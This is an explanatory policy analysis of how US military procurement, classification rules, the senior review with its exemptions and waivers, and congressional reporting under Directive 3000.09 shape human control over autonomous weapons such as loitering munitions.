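# Governance obstacles to human control over autonomous weapons in military procurement and command

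## What is human control over an autonomous weapon, and who has to provide it?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, before the present interest in artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a flying munition that can reportedly pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator. Both examples come from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis of how the US military classifies these weapons.

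Many governments say that people must keep control over autonomous weapons. Human control means the practical ability of people to decide when, where and against what a weapon uses force, and to stop it. Engineering provides part of that ability, and the institutions that buy, test, approve, staff and command the weapon provide the rest. For example, an abort button is of little use if the operator is watching too many drones to press it in time.

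The United States has the most detailed public record of these arrangements. Its central document is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No update had been made public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

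### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's classes depend mainly on what the operator does, and much less on how advanced the technology is. The 2023 directive treats operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons. They choose their own targets, but an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Writers on the subject often call the operator-supervised arrangement "human on the loop", the semi-autonomous one "human in the loop", and a weapon with no supervisor "human out of the loop".

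Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The 2023 directive's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular flotilla of ships, and it excludes a general type, such as one model of tank. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous when sent against a tank column that an operator has seen and chosen, but autonomous when sent to look for any tank of a given model in a valley, even with the same cameras and software.

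A weapon's class can also depend on the procedures for using it. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is choosing what they hit. The directive classifies them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. An engineer therefore could not determine the missile's class by examining the missile alone.

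The directive excludes seven categories, among them mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities. It also excludes unarmed platforms, which matters for drones that can carry either sensors or a warhead. Because it excludes systems that are not weapons, it leaves out most decision-support systems, which find or rank targets for people but do not fire. A person may therefore approve every strike but still be choosing from a list that software drew up. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for broader definitions that would treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

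### One drone in several classes

The Altius, a small drone made by the US defence technology company Anduril, shows how one piece of hardware can move between these classes. The original models, the Altius 600 and 700, carry surveillance sensors or electronic-warfare equipment. In October 2022 Anduril announced armed versions of both (Breaking Defense, 2022). These are loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target and then strike it with a built-in warhead. The company called the platform autonomous and said it had demonstrated target recognition and coordinated strikes, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* describes how one operator can fly several at once and give each a different mission.

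When the Altius carries only sensors, it is an unarmed platform and the directive does not apply. If it carried a warhead and its software selected and attacked targets while an operator watched, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Anduril has marketed it in roughly those terms, with an operator "on the loop". But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described a stricter practice. The drone could reportedly run the whole mission, but a person had to decide whether to attack or abort once it had identified a possible target. Operated that way, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon.

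This account comes from a company executive and is three years old, so it is weak evidence of how any army uses the drone today. The question matters to the US Army now. Roaten (2026), in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*, reported that a US soldier had operated the larger armed model, the Altius-700M, in an exercise, and that its range is about 290 kilometres. Approving each attack at that distance requires a communications link that survives enemy jamming. If the link fails, the drone must either give up the attack or continue without its operator, and whoever sets that rule in effect decides which class of weapon the army has.

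The Turkish Kargu-2 drone has already caused a dispute over human control. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM rejects. Nobody can settle the dispute from the drone's design, because the two sides disagree about how its users set it up on the day.

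### What the competing standards require

US policy does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to take part in every decision to fire. The 2023 directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who understands a weapon, sets the area and hours in which it may operate, and judges the risk to civilians acceptable could meet the standard without seeing any of the targets.

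Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This could change, because the directive does not ban such weapons and contains a procedure for approving them. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any. Campaigners expect the restraint to be short-lived. In February 2026 the Pentagon refused to accept the AI company Anthropic's limits on using its products in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described the refusal as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The refusal does show that the Pentagon wants to keep the option open, but not how it would use it.

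The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term and argued that the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. There is a good case for this, because a ship attacked by a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond and could be sunk if a person had to approve each interception. The same requirement might be workable for a drone searching for vehicles near a town. But with a flexible standard, outsiders, and sometimes insiders, have no fixed point at which they can say it has been breached.

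"Meaningful human control" is the best-known rival phrase in the international debate, and it has no agreed definition either. Just Security finds the two phrases equally ambiguous, but "control" emphasizes whether someone can still affect the weapon while it is operating, whereas "judgment" can be complete before launch. A munition that searches an area for six hours after its last contact with a commander fits more easily under the US phrase, provided that the commander thought carefully beforehand. Supporters of meaningful human control would ask what the commander could have known about the particular people and objects the munition struck.

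Two official texts from 2026 are more concrete. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An operator could meet this modest standard by correcting a weapon after its first wrong strike. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June goes further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the weapon selected its targets. These requirements are much more precise, but they do not specify how much time a person should have to decide.

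### Five parts of practical control

Neither slogan is much help in checking whether control exists. It is easier to break control into five parts and look for each.

Knowledge of how the weapon behaves comes before the others, because a person who cannot predict what it will do in fog, among civilian lorries or against decoys is guessing when they launch it. The 2023 directive covers this fairly fully, requiring displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and training in the limits of its autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

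The time a person has to decide receives less attention. The directive requires weapons to complete their attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek further input. It sets no minimum time for a person to make a decision. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes on more target identification and shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

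Someone must also have the authority to decide. An operator may see that an attack is going wrong but lack permission to cancel it, or may have permission on paper but need a superior's agreement in practice. The directive requires everyone who "authorize[s] the use of, direct[s] the use of, or operate[s]" weapons to follow the law of war and rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a military may use force. It leaves commanders to choose which rank has the authority to decide.

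One part of human control is a working means to stop the weapon, which requires a control for issuing the command, a communications link to carry it, and enough remaining flight time for it to matter. Only the definition of operator-supervised weapons includes the ability to halt an engagement. For other weapons, the directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and it adopts a general principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour.

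Finally, a person has to answer for the result and know in advance that they will. The White House memorandum states that commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for lawful use at every level of command. This accountability works as a control only if an investigator can later find out who decided what, which is why the record-keeping clause in the Senate draft matters.

One part of control cannot replace another. An Altius operator who approves each attack has authority, but may be short of time if they are running several drones. The operator also lacks knowledge if the drone's target recognition makes mistakes that nobody has explained.

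### From stated need to use

Several offices provide the five parts, or fail to, over the years it takes to develop and field a weapon. *Responsible procurement of military AI* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machine will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. By that account, much of what a commander can control is decided before the commander sees the weapon. The table shows the usual US sequence, though real programmes overlap the stages and repeat some of them.

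| Stage | Who acts | What the stage settles about control |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces in operations, working through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer | Whether the weapon must act very fast or without a radio link, which limits time to decide and the means to stop it |
| Requirement | The military services (army, navy and so on), which write it; the chairman, who assesses it | Which aspects of control become measurable demands |
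| Contract | The programme office, which manages the purchase, and the company | What the military may learn about the software, and who may change it |
| Development | The company's engineers, with Pentagon research officials overseeing early tests | How target recognition, the operator's display and the abort function work |
| Testing | Service testers; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards and evaluates selected weapons | What anyone knows about the weapon's behaviour with typical users |
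| Approval | Lawyers, who conduct the legal review; for certain autonomous weapons, the three top officials of the senior review | The class, targets and settings in which forces may use the weapon |
| Training | The services, which certify operators | Whether operators know the weapon's limits and have practised stopping it |
| Use | Combatant commanders, their subordinates and operators | Who may authorise an attack, how many weapons each operator handles, and who answers for the result |

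The services that build the weapon and train its crews are thus separate from the commands that fight with it. That separation may soon become less clear. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, and that an internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for it to begin operating. The Pentagon is still discussing the command's powers with Congress. A headquarters that both acquired drones and had a say in their use could quickly pass lessons from operators to designers, but fewer outsiders would be in a position to object.

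### How a promise fails while everyone follows the rules

Suppose a government promises that a human will approve every attack by a new loitering munition. A combatant command asks for a weapon that can strike many vehicles at long range. The written requirement lists range, warhead, accuracy and "operator approval", but doesn't specify how long the operator should have or what the screen should show. The company builds an approval button that meets the requirement. Testers confirm that the button works, using one operator per drone because the test plan calls for it. The officials who classify the weapon see that a person selects every target and correctly call it semi-autonomous. The service trains and certifies its crews.

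When war begins, a commander who is short of crews gives each operator six drones. If every drone proposes one target a minute, the operator has at most ten seconds for each decision. Most people would soon be approving almost everything. A human would still approve each attack, so the government could truthfully say it had kept its promise, but the operator would no longer have the time and knowledge that made the approval valuable.

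The 2023 directive has provisions that might catch the problem. Combatant commanders must use weapons consistently with their design, testing, training and approval, and the services must watch for changes in conditions that call for new tests. But in this example, nobody wrote down one operator per drone as a condition of safe use, so a commander who departs from that ratio contradicts no document. Every office has done its own job and taken the previous office's work as given. The standard itself applies mainly to what a weapon's design allows people to do.

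A gap in human control can also open during an attack, even with good equipment and enough staff. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a commander has chosen a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm searched and hit something unlawful.

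## Which approvals must an autonomous weapon pass, and where do they stop short?

The 2023 directive requires three top Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three to approve them again before fielding (making them available for operational use). This senior review is in addition to the ordinary rules for buying, testing and legally examining weapons. Many weapons do not undergo the senior review. The directive exempts four categories, and whether a weapon belongs in one depends partly on how the military intends to use it.

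### What the officials check

Three officials must agree at each of the two reviews, before development and before fielding, so any one of them can stop a weapon. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office oversees buying and maintaining equipment, before fielding. The service that wants the weapon submits the request. A working group supports the approvers, with members from the Pentagon's policy, engineering, acquisition, testing, AI and legal offices and from the Joint Staff.

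The 2023 directive lists what the approvers must verify on each occasion:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment in the planned way of using the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the displays, controls, doctrine, tactics and training allow this |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or seek further input | No separate item |
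| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for its use account for the risk to them | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the chance and the consequences of failure | Safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance, and have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
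| Training and displays | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training, and trained operators can readily understand the displays |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Use of the weapon will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | Lawyers have completed the legal review |

Before development, the approvers can examine only a design and plans. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests and demonstrations, so the later review is stricter about human judgment. The list of requirements for fielding has no separate item on time and area, but the directive's general policy still requires tests to give confidence on that point.

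Neither list sets a numerical threshold. The directive has the research under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. An approver who thought an operator had too little time to judge a target could base an objection only on the word "appropriate".

The 2012 version of the directive also required a senior review, but Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security who has long advocated military drones and AI, told Breaking Defense that it had not explained how to carry one out. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added the working group and a one-page flow chart. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant as a green light for commanders and project managers. Mary Wareham, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, objected for much the same reason: "It's not a policy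 of self-restraint." People who disagreed about autonomous weapons thus agreed that the revision tells a programme office how to get a weapon approved.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

The 2023 directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they have no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend an occupied base, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, as long as they target equipment;
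- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that target equipment in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

Exempt weapons must still meet the standard of appropriate human judgment and undergo testing and legal review, but they do not need the three approvers' signatures.

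Defences against salvos are exempt because missiles can arrive faster than a person can select them one by one, which is also why the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes. The 2012 version already exempted such systems, and the 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon and the place it protects can be far apart. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed, even with no supervisor on site. This could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, or kill people if the system fired in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The exemption requires an operator-supervised weapon, but the definition of that class concerns what the design lets an operator do and does not expressly require a working connection at the moment of attack.

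The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, new in 2023, is harder to contain. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. A supply robot with an autonomous cannon could wander near enemy tanks and fight them without anyone having sought senior approval. Limiting the exemption to attacks on equipment offers little reassurance, because tanks usually have people inside. This is about the widest reading the words allow, and a Pentagon lawyer might well reject it, since the robot would still need an operator able to stop it. But the directive does not define "defending", and the service that wants the robot would be the first to interpret the word.

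### A loitering munition with two modes

To see how the exemptions work, suppose the US Army wants a new loitering munition. In its operator mode, a soldier watches the video feed and picks a vehicle for the munition to strike. Enemy jamming often cuts the radio link, so the manufacturer adds a search mode. If the link fails, the munition searches a set area for one model of tank and attacks the first it finds.

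The flow chart in the 2023 directive contains four questions, and a yes to any of them takes the weapon past the senior review.

The weapon needs review because no earlier approval covers it and it is not solely semi-autonomous. Its operator mode is semi-autonomous, because a soldier selects each target. Its search mode is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific target group, so the soldier who launches the munition leaves the choice of target to the software. The review requirement expressly covers weapons that have both kinds of mode.

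The army must seek approval for the munition before formal development and again before fielding, because no exemption applies. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend people or crewed platforms from a fast or massive attack. The munition is not defending anything, and nobody can supervise its search mode, which starts only when the link has failed. For the same reasons, it does not qualify under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The exemption for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not apply either, because the munition has an explosive warhead.

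The approvers would have good reason to examine the search mode closely. The munition cannot receive further input once it has lost its link, so its safety depends on the limits of the search area and on its ability to abandon the search. The approvers would also have to consider what else could match the target description. An allied army may use the same tank, or the enemy crew may have abandoned theirs beside a hospital.

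The army could avoid the review by redesigning the munition so that, after losing its link, it continues only towards a vehicle the soldier had already picked. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, could likewise pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous in substance as well as on paper, because a person chose what it would hit.

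The army could also keep the search mode in the software, declare that it does not intend to use it, and instruct crews in the manuals to leave it switched off. The exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons without modes in which "they are intended to function" autonomously, so the army could then answer yes to the question about semi-autonomous use without changing the hardware or code.

The directive has two safeguards against misuse of this exemption. The acquisition under secretary must ensure that the Pentagon's buying rules require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A commander who switched on the search mode during heavy jamming without that approval would therefore break the directive. Soldiers would be most tempted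 to do so in the middle of a battle with no working link. But the three approvers would never have examined the mode, and testers might have spent little time on it because the army had promised not to use it.

There is a serious argument for classifying weapons by their intended use. Programmers can give many guided weapons new functions, so a rule based on everything a weapon might conceivably do would require three very busy officials to review many ordinary weapons. But Just Security warns that some weapons that could already operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. A change of orders could make those weapons operate fully autonomously without a redesign.

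### What a software update does

Suppose the army submits the munition openly, and the officials approve it for use against one tank model in open country. A year later, the company delivers an update that adds a second tank model and allows searches in towns. Under the 2023 directive, an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. This update changes both the targets and the environment, so it would need approval before formal development and again before fielding.

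Most updates would be harder to judge. For example, the company might retrain the recognition software on new pictures so that it finds more tanks under camouflage nets, which changes the algorithm but not the mission. The directive gives no percentage or test for deciding when a changed algorithm differs "substantially", so the programme office has to judge for itself. The right comparison is with the weapon that the officials approved. If staff compare each release only with the one before it, ten small changes could take the munition well outside its approval without any single change looking large.

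If the army had instead avoided senior review by declaring the search mode unintended, it would have to seek approval for an update that brought the mode into use, because the update would count as modifying a weapon that had never gone through that review. But if the munition had only its operator mode, no update to its recognition software would trigger senior review, even one that changed which vehicles it highlighted for the soldier. The army would still have to test that critical safety features had not degraded, and the Congressional Research Service notes that changes caused by machine learning can also require a weapon to be tested again. How much protection this gives depends on whether testers have the capacity to keep up with updates, which are likely to be frequent because the directive requires that programmers be able to revise the software rapidly with new data.

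### Who sends a weapon to review, and when

The working group could help with many of these questions because it has lawyers and testers from outside the programme office, and part of its job is to advise whether a weapon needs senior approval. Under the 2023 directive, however, it gives this advice when a military service, Special Operations Command or a defence agency asks for it, so the organisation that wants the weapon decides whether to ask. Since 2023, a programme manager who is unsure has been able to consult the group, but one who wants to avoid its advice can record the weapon as semi-autonomous and proceed without asking.

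Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office when the revision appeared, described the group as a clearing house for people unsure about their systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that he also confirmed many such conversations were taking place. That is some evidence that services ask the group, but it does not show how often they decide for themselves, which nobody outside the Pentagon could easily find out.

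The timing of the earlier review can also be unclear. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. For other programmes, under the directive, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology phase. The senior review does not apply before formal development. Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T" (science and technology work). According to Breaking Defense, this excluded even the most advanced programmes of early 2023, such as the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, because they were still experiments.

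These definitions suit a weapon that the Pentagon designs with a contractor over several years. But suppose a company developed the loitering munition with its own money and has already sold it abroad. The design was finished before the Pentagon became a customer, so the Pentagon never held a preliminary design review. The directive states that a weapon which the Pentagon will develop and then field needs both reviews, and an official could reasonably infer that a finished product needs only the one before fielding. Senior officials would then first examine the search mode in a working weapon, when changing it was no longer cheap, perhaps with a production line running and soldiers waiting for delivery.

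A service would still have to pass the fielding review if it bought a munition ready-made or called it a prototype. The 2023 directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use "regardless of the acquisition approach", and names major programmes, faster "middle tier" purchases and prototypes as examples. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but a unit that took experimental munitions abroad and fired them at an enemy would have put them into operational use, even if it had labelled the deployment an experiment. This is the strongest clause in the procedure, but it applies only to weapons that somebody has recognized as autonomous and not exempt, so a weapon misclassified at the start could avoid the review.

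### The waiver for urgent military need

Even when a weapon clearly needs the review, any of the four approving officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-highest civilian, to waive it in cases of "urgent military need". The 2023 directive does not define that phrase, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards.

A waiver covers only the senior review and the requirements that go with it. The general duties to design for human judgment, test the weapon and conduct a legal review appear elsewhere in the directive and remain in force. A service cannot request a waiver itself, because the request must come from one of the under secretaries or the vice chairman. In the army's case, one of them would have to tell the Deputy Secretary that the munition with its search mode was needed too urgently to wait for a decision from three officials, possibly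 including the person making the request.

Skipping the review would sometimes be sensible. If an enemy began jamming every US drone in the first week of a war, a month spent preparing a review could lead to many deaths. But jamming is also the usual reason for wanting a search mode. The conditions that make the mode useful could therefore also justify skipping the review, and the directive leaves the Deputy Secretary to decide when they do.

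### What is publicly known about reviews and waivers

In March 2019, more than six years after the original directive created the senior review, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. A third, more ordinary possibility is that programme offices designed or described their weapons to stay within the exemptions. No public information shows which explanation is correct.

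Since the 2023 revision, the Pentagon has not repeated the statement or replaced it with a number. At a conference in August 2023, a senior official told DefenseScoop that "we have started that process" but said the details were classified. The following month, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and gave no explicit reason. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming.

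The public therefore knows of no named weapon that has passed the senior review, failed it or avoided it through a waiver. Secrecy about individual weapons is defensible, because an enemy could learn from an approval what a weapon can do. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing only that officials had considered, say, nine weapons and rejected two. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell a demanding review from one that approves everything.

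NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official in June 2026 as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The official may have been describing present practice, but the directive does not require a human operator in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) confirms.

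### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has responded to this silence by adding reporting requirements to the yearly National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to describe the change and give reasons for it. The requirements in the 2025 and 2026 acts cover reviews and waivers.

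Section 1066 of the 2025 act, the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires a yearly report to the same committees. The report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved under the directive and those that have received a waiver, with dates for both. It must also list the weapons under review and those that officials did not approve. The first report was due on 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary of Defense determined were relevant. The requirement ends on 31 December 2029.

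The Pentagon must submit each report in unclassified form, although it may add a classified annex. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) singled out this requirement as notable for public transparency, and the enacted text kept the wording. But the law requires delivery only to the committees, so even an unclassified report may not be made public. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have released the first report, and the next is due on 31 December 2026.

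Section 1061 (*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*) of the U.S. Congress' 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reasons, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. Unlike the yearly reports, this duty has no end date. The section also requires the yearly lists to include weapons for which officials waived a legal review, weapons still under legal review, and weapons not approved in a legal review.

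In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the AI provisions of these acts, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) see the waiver notice as the latest of several attempts by Congress to learn whether and how the Pentagon applies the directive. The notice should make a quiet waiver much riskier for the Deputy Secretary, who must expect questions from the committees within weeks. But it cannot prevent one, because the 30 days begin when the Pentagon issues the waiver, and forces could use the weapon many times before the committees receive the notice.

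The yearly report also has gaps. Its title mentions deployment, but none of the four required lists covers where forces have deployed a weapon or how often they have used it. Congress will learn most about weapons that the Pentagon has already recognized as needing review, because the law does not require a list of weapons that officials have classified as semi-autonomous, or their reasons. If the army declared its munition's search mode unintended, the munition would probably appear in none of the lists, and there would be no waiver notice because nobody would have needed a waiver.

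Both sections also apply to any later version of the directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid them by issuing a replacement. But they require the Pentagon only to report on the procedure, not to keep it. If a new directive exempted more weapons or abolished the senior review, the Pentagon could still comply by sending Congress shorter lists.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum does not name a clause to change. The new text must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's wider policy.

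The memorandum attributes undue bureaucracy to earlier administrations and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise calls for both faster adoption and responsible use. A drafter could cite the memorandum to support either shortening or strengthening the senior review, depending on whether they considered the review an unnecessary barrier.

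The best argument for the order is that the old schedule was too slow. Horowitz explained in 2023 that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this timetable had prompted the revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months. A yearly review would also let officials correct a definition soon after it causes trouble. The definition of a specific target group is a good candidate, because it leaves unclear whether a drone swarm may hunt single tanks from a formation that has scattered. Just Security urged the Pentagon to use the update to clarify how tightly bound such a group must be, without overhauling the whole directive.

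CSIS supports the fixed cycle, the first in the directive's history, but argues that the revision will matter only if it extends the definition of an autonomous weapon to targeting software. This would close a large gap but also bring much more software under the directive. Unless the Pentagon changed the exemptions or added staff, the same few officials could have many more systems to examine. It is hard to widen the review and speed it up at the same time, and the memorandum contains no guidance on which should take priority.

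Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, set out the main objections in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. Gallego argued that a 90-day deadline left doubt about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks, and that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allied forces or civilians. He also argued that an enemy would have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing citizens of a country that hosts US forces, because the host government might then withdraw the bases or overflight permission those forces depend on.

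This argument should matter even to officials who care mainly about military advantage, because its premise is that the military needs reliable weapons to be able to fight abroad. The letter's six questions are less pointed. They cover friendly fire, civilian harm, enemy manipulation, briefings for allies and whether the Pentagon has staff assigned to prevent civilian deaths. Only one directly concerns the content of the new directive, and none mentions the exemptions, the waiver or the three approvers. Hegseth could have answered all six without revealing whether the senior review would remain. Gallego requested replies by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter the week after he sent it.

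Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, and that the 2023 text was written to adapt to new technology. But commanders have stronger reasons to distrust a weapon that might attack their own troops than one that works well against tanks but occasionally mistakes a civilian lorry for one, so the military's interest in reliability protects its troops better than civilians. Horowitz also thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that human decisions are central to the use of force.

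No new directive was public three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a directive without publishing it, since the 2024 act requires notice only to the committees. When a new text appears, the first clauses to check will be the definition of a specific target group, the wording on intended use in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, the review before fielding and the conditions for a waiver. All of these are Pentagon policy, which the department can revise without a vote in Congress. Some requirements would become law under pending bills, including the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced three days after the president signed the order.

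## Why is human control hard to write into a weapon's requirements?

A requirement is a written statement of what a weapon must do and how well. "The munition shall fly 40 kilometres with a full warhead" is a requirement because a company can design for it and a tester can measure whether the munition flew that far. They can't do the same with "The operator shall keep control" until somebody decides what control consists of and which test result would count as failure.

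Armed forces write requirements before they ask companies for bids. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, divide a typical purchase into six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying technical requirements, inviting bids, choosing a supplier, managing the contract and reviewing the result. They say the second phase involves writing requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable", and warn that safeguards left out then may be difficult to add later.

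A contractor has little reason to build more than the contract describes, although companies sometimes add features to attract buyers. Extra features add weight, cost or delay, and a rival who omitted them could offer a lower price. Testers can measure a weapon against a stated figure, but without one they have only their opinion. The 2023 directive requires them to analyse unexpected behaviour, which no requirement could list in advance. But a tester who finds that operators have too little time to react can only report the problem. If the contract set no minimum time, the company has met its obligations and can charge for a redesign.

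### From a promise to a specification

Goussac and Boulanin argue that states use procurement to carry out legal duties and policy promises as well as to acquire equipment. The most direct legal duty is the review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Article 36 obliges parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers need facts for this review, such as how often the weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, and a supplier may not have collected them unless a requirement demanded it.

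Most official statements on military AI include some form of "traceability", which means roughly that the people responsible for a system can understand how it works and how its makers developed it. A buyer has to turn this principle into a list of documents, logs and training that a company must deliver.

Goussac and Boulanin derive three duties for buyers from the legal and policy texts. Buyers must ask whether they need the AI capability at all, be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. The first duty has a large effect on human control. If an army asks for a munition that strikes vehicles beyond the reach of any reliable radio link, it has ruled out human supervision of the final approach before design begins. A buyer who asks why the range must be so long may learn that a shorter range is enough.

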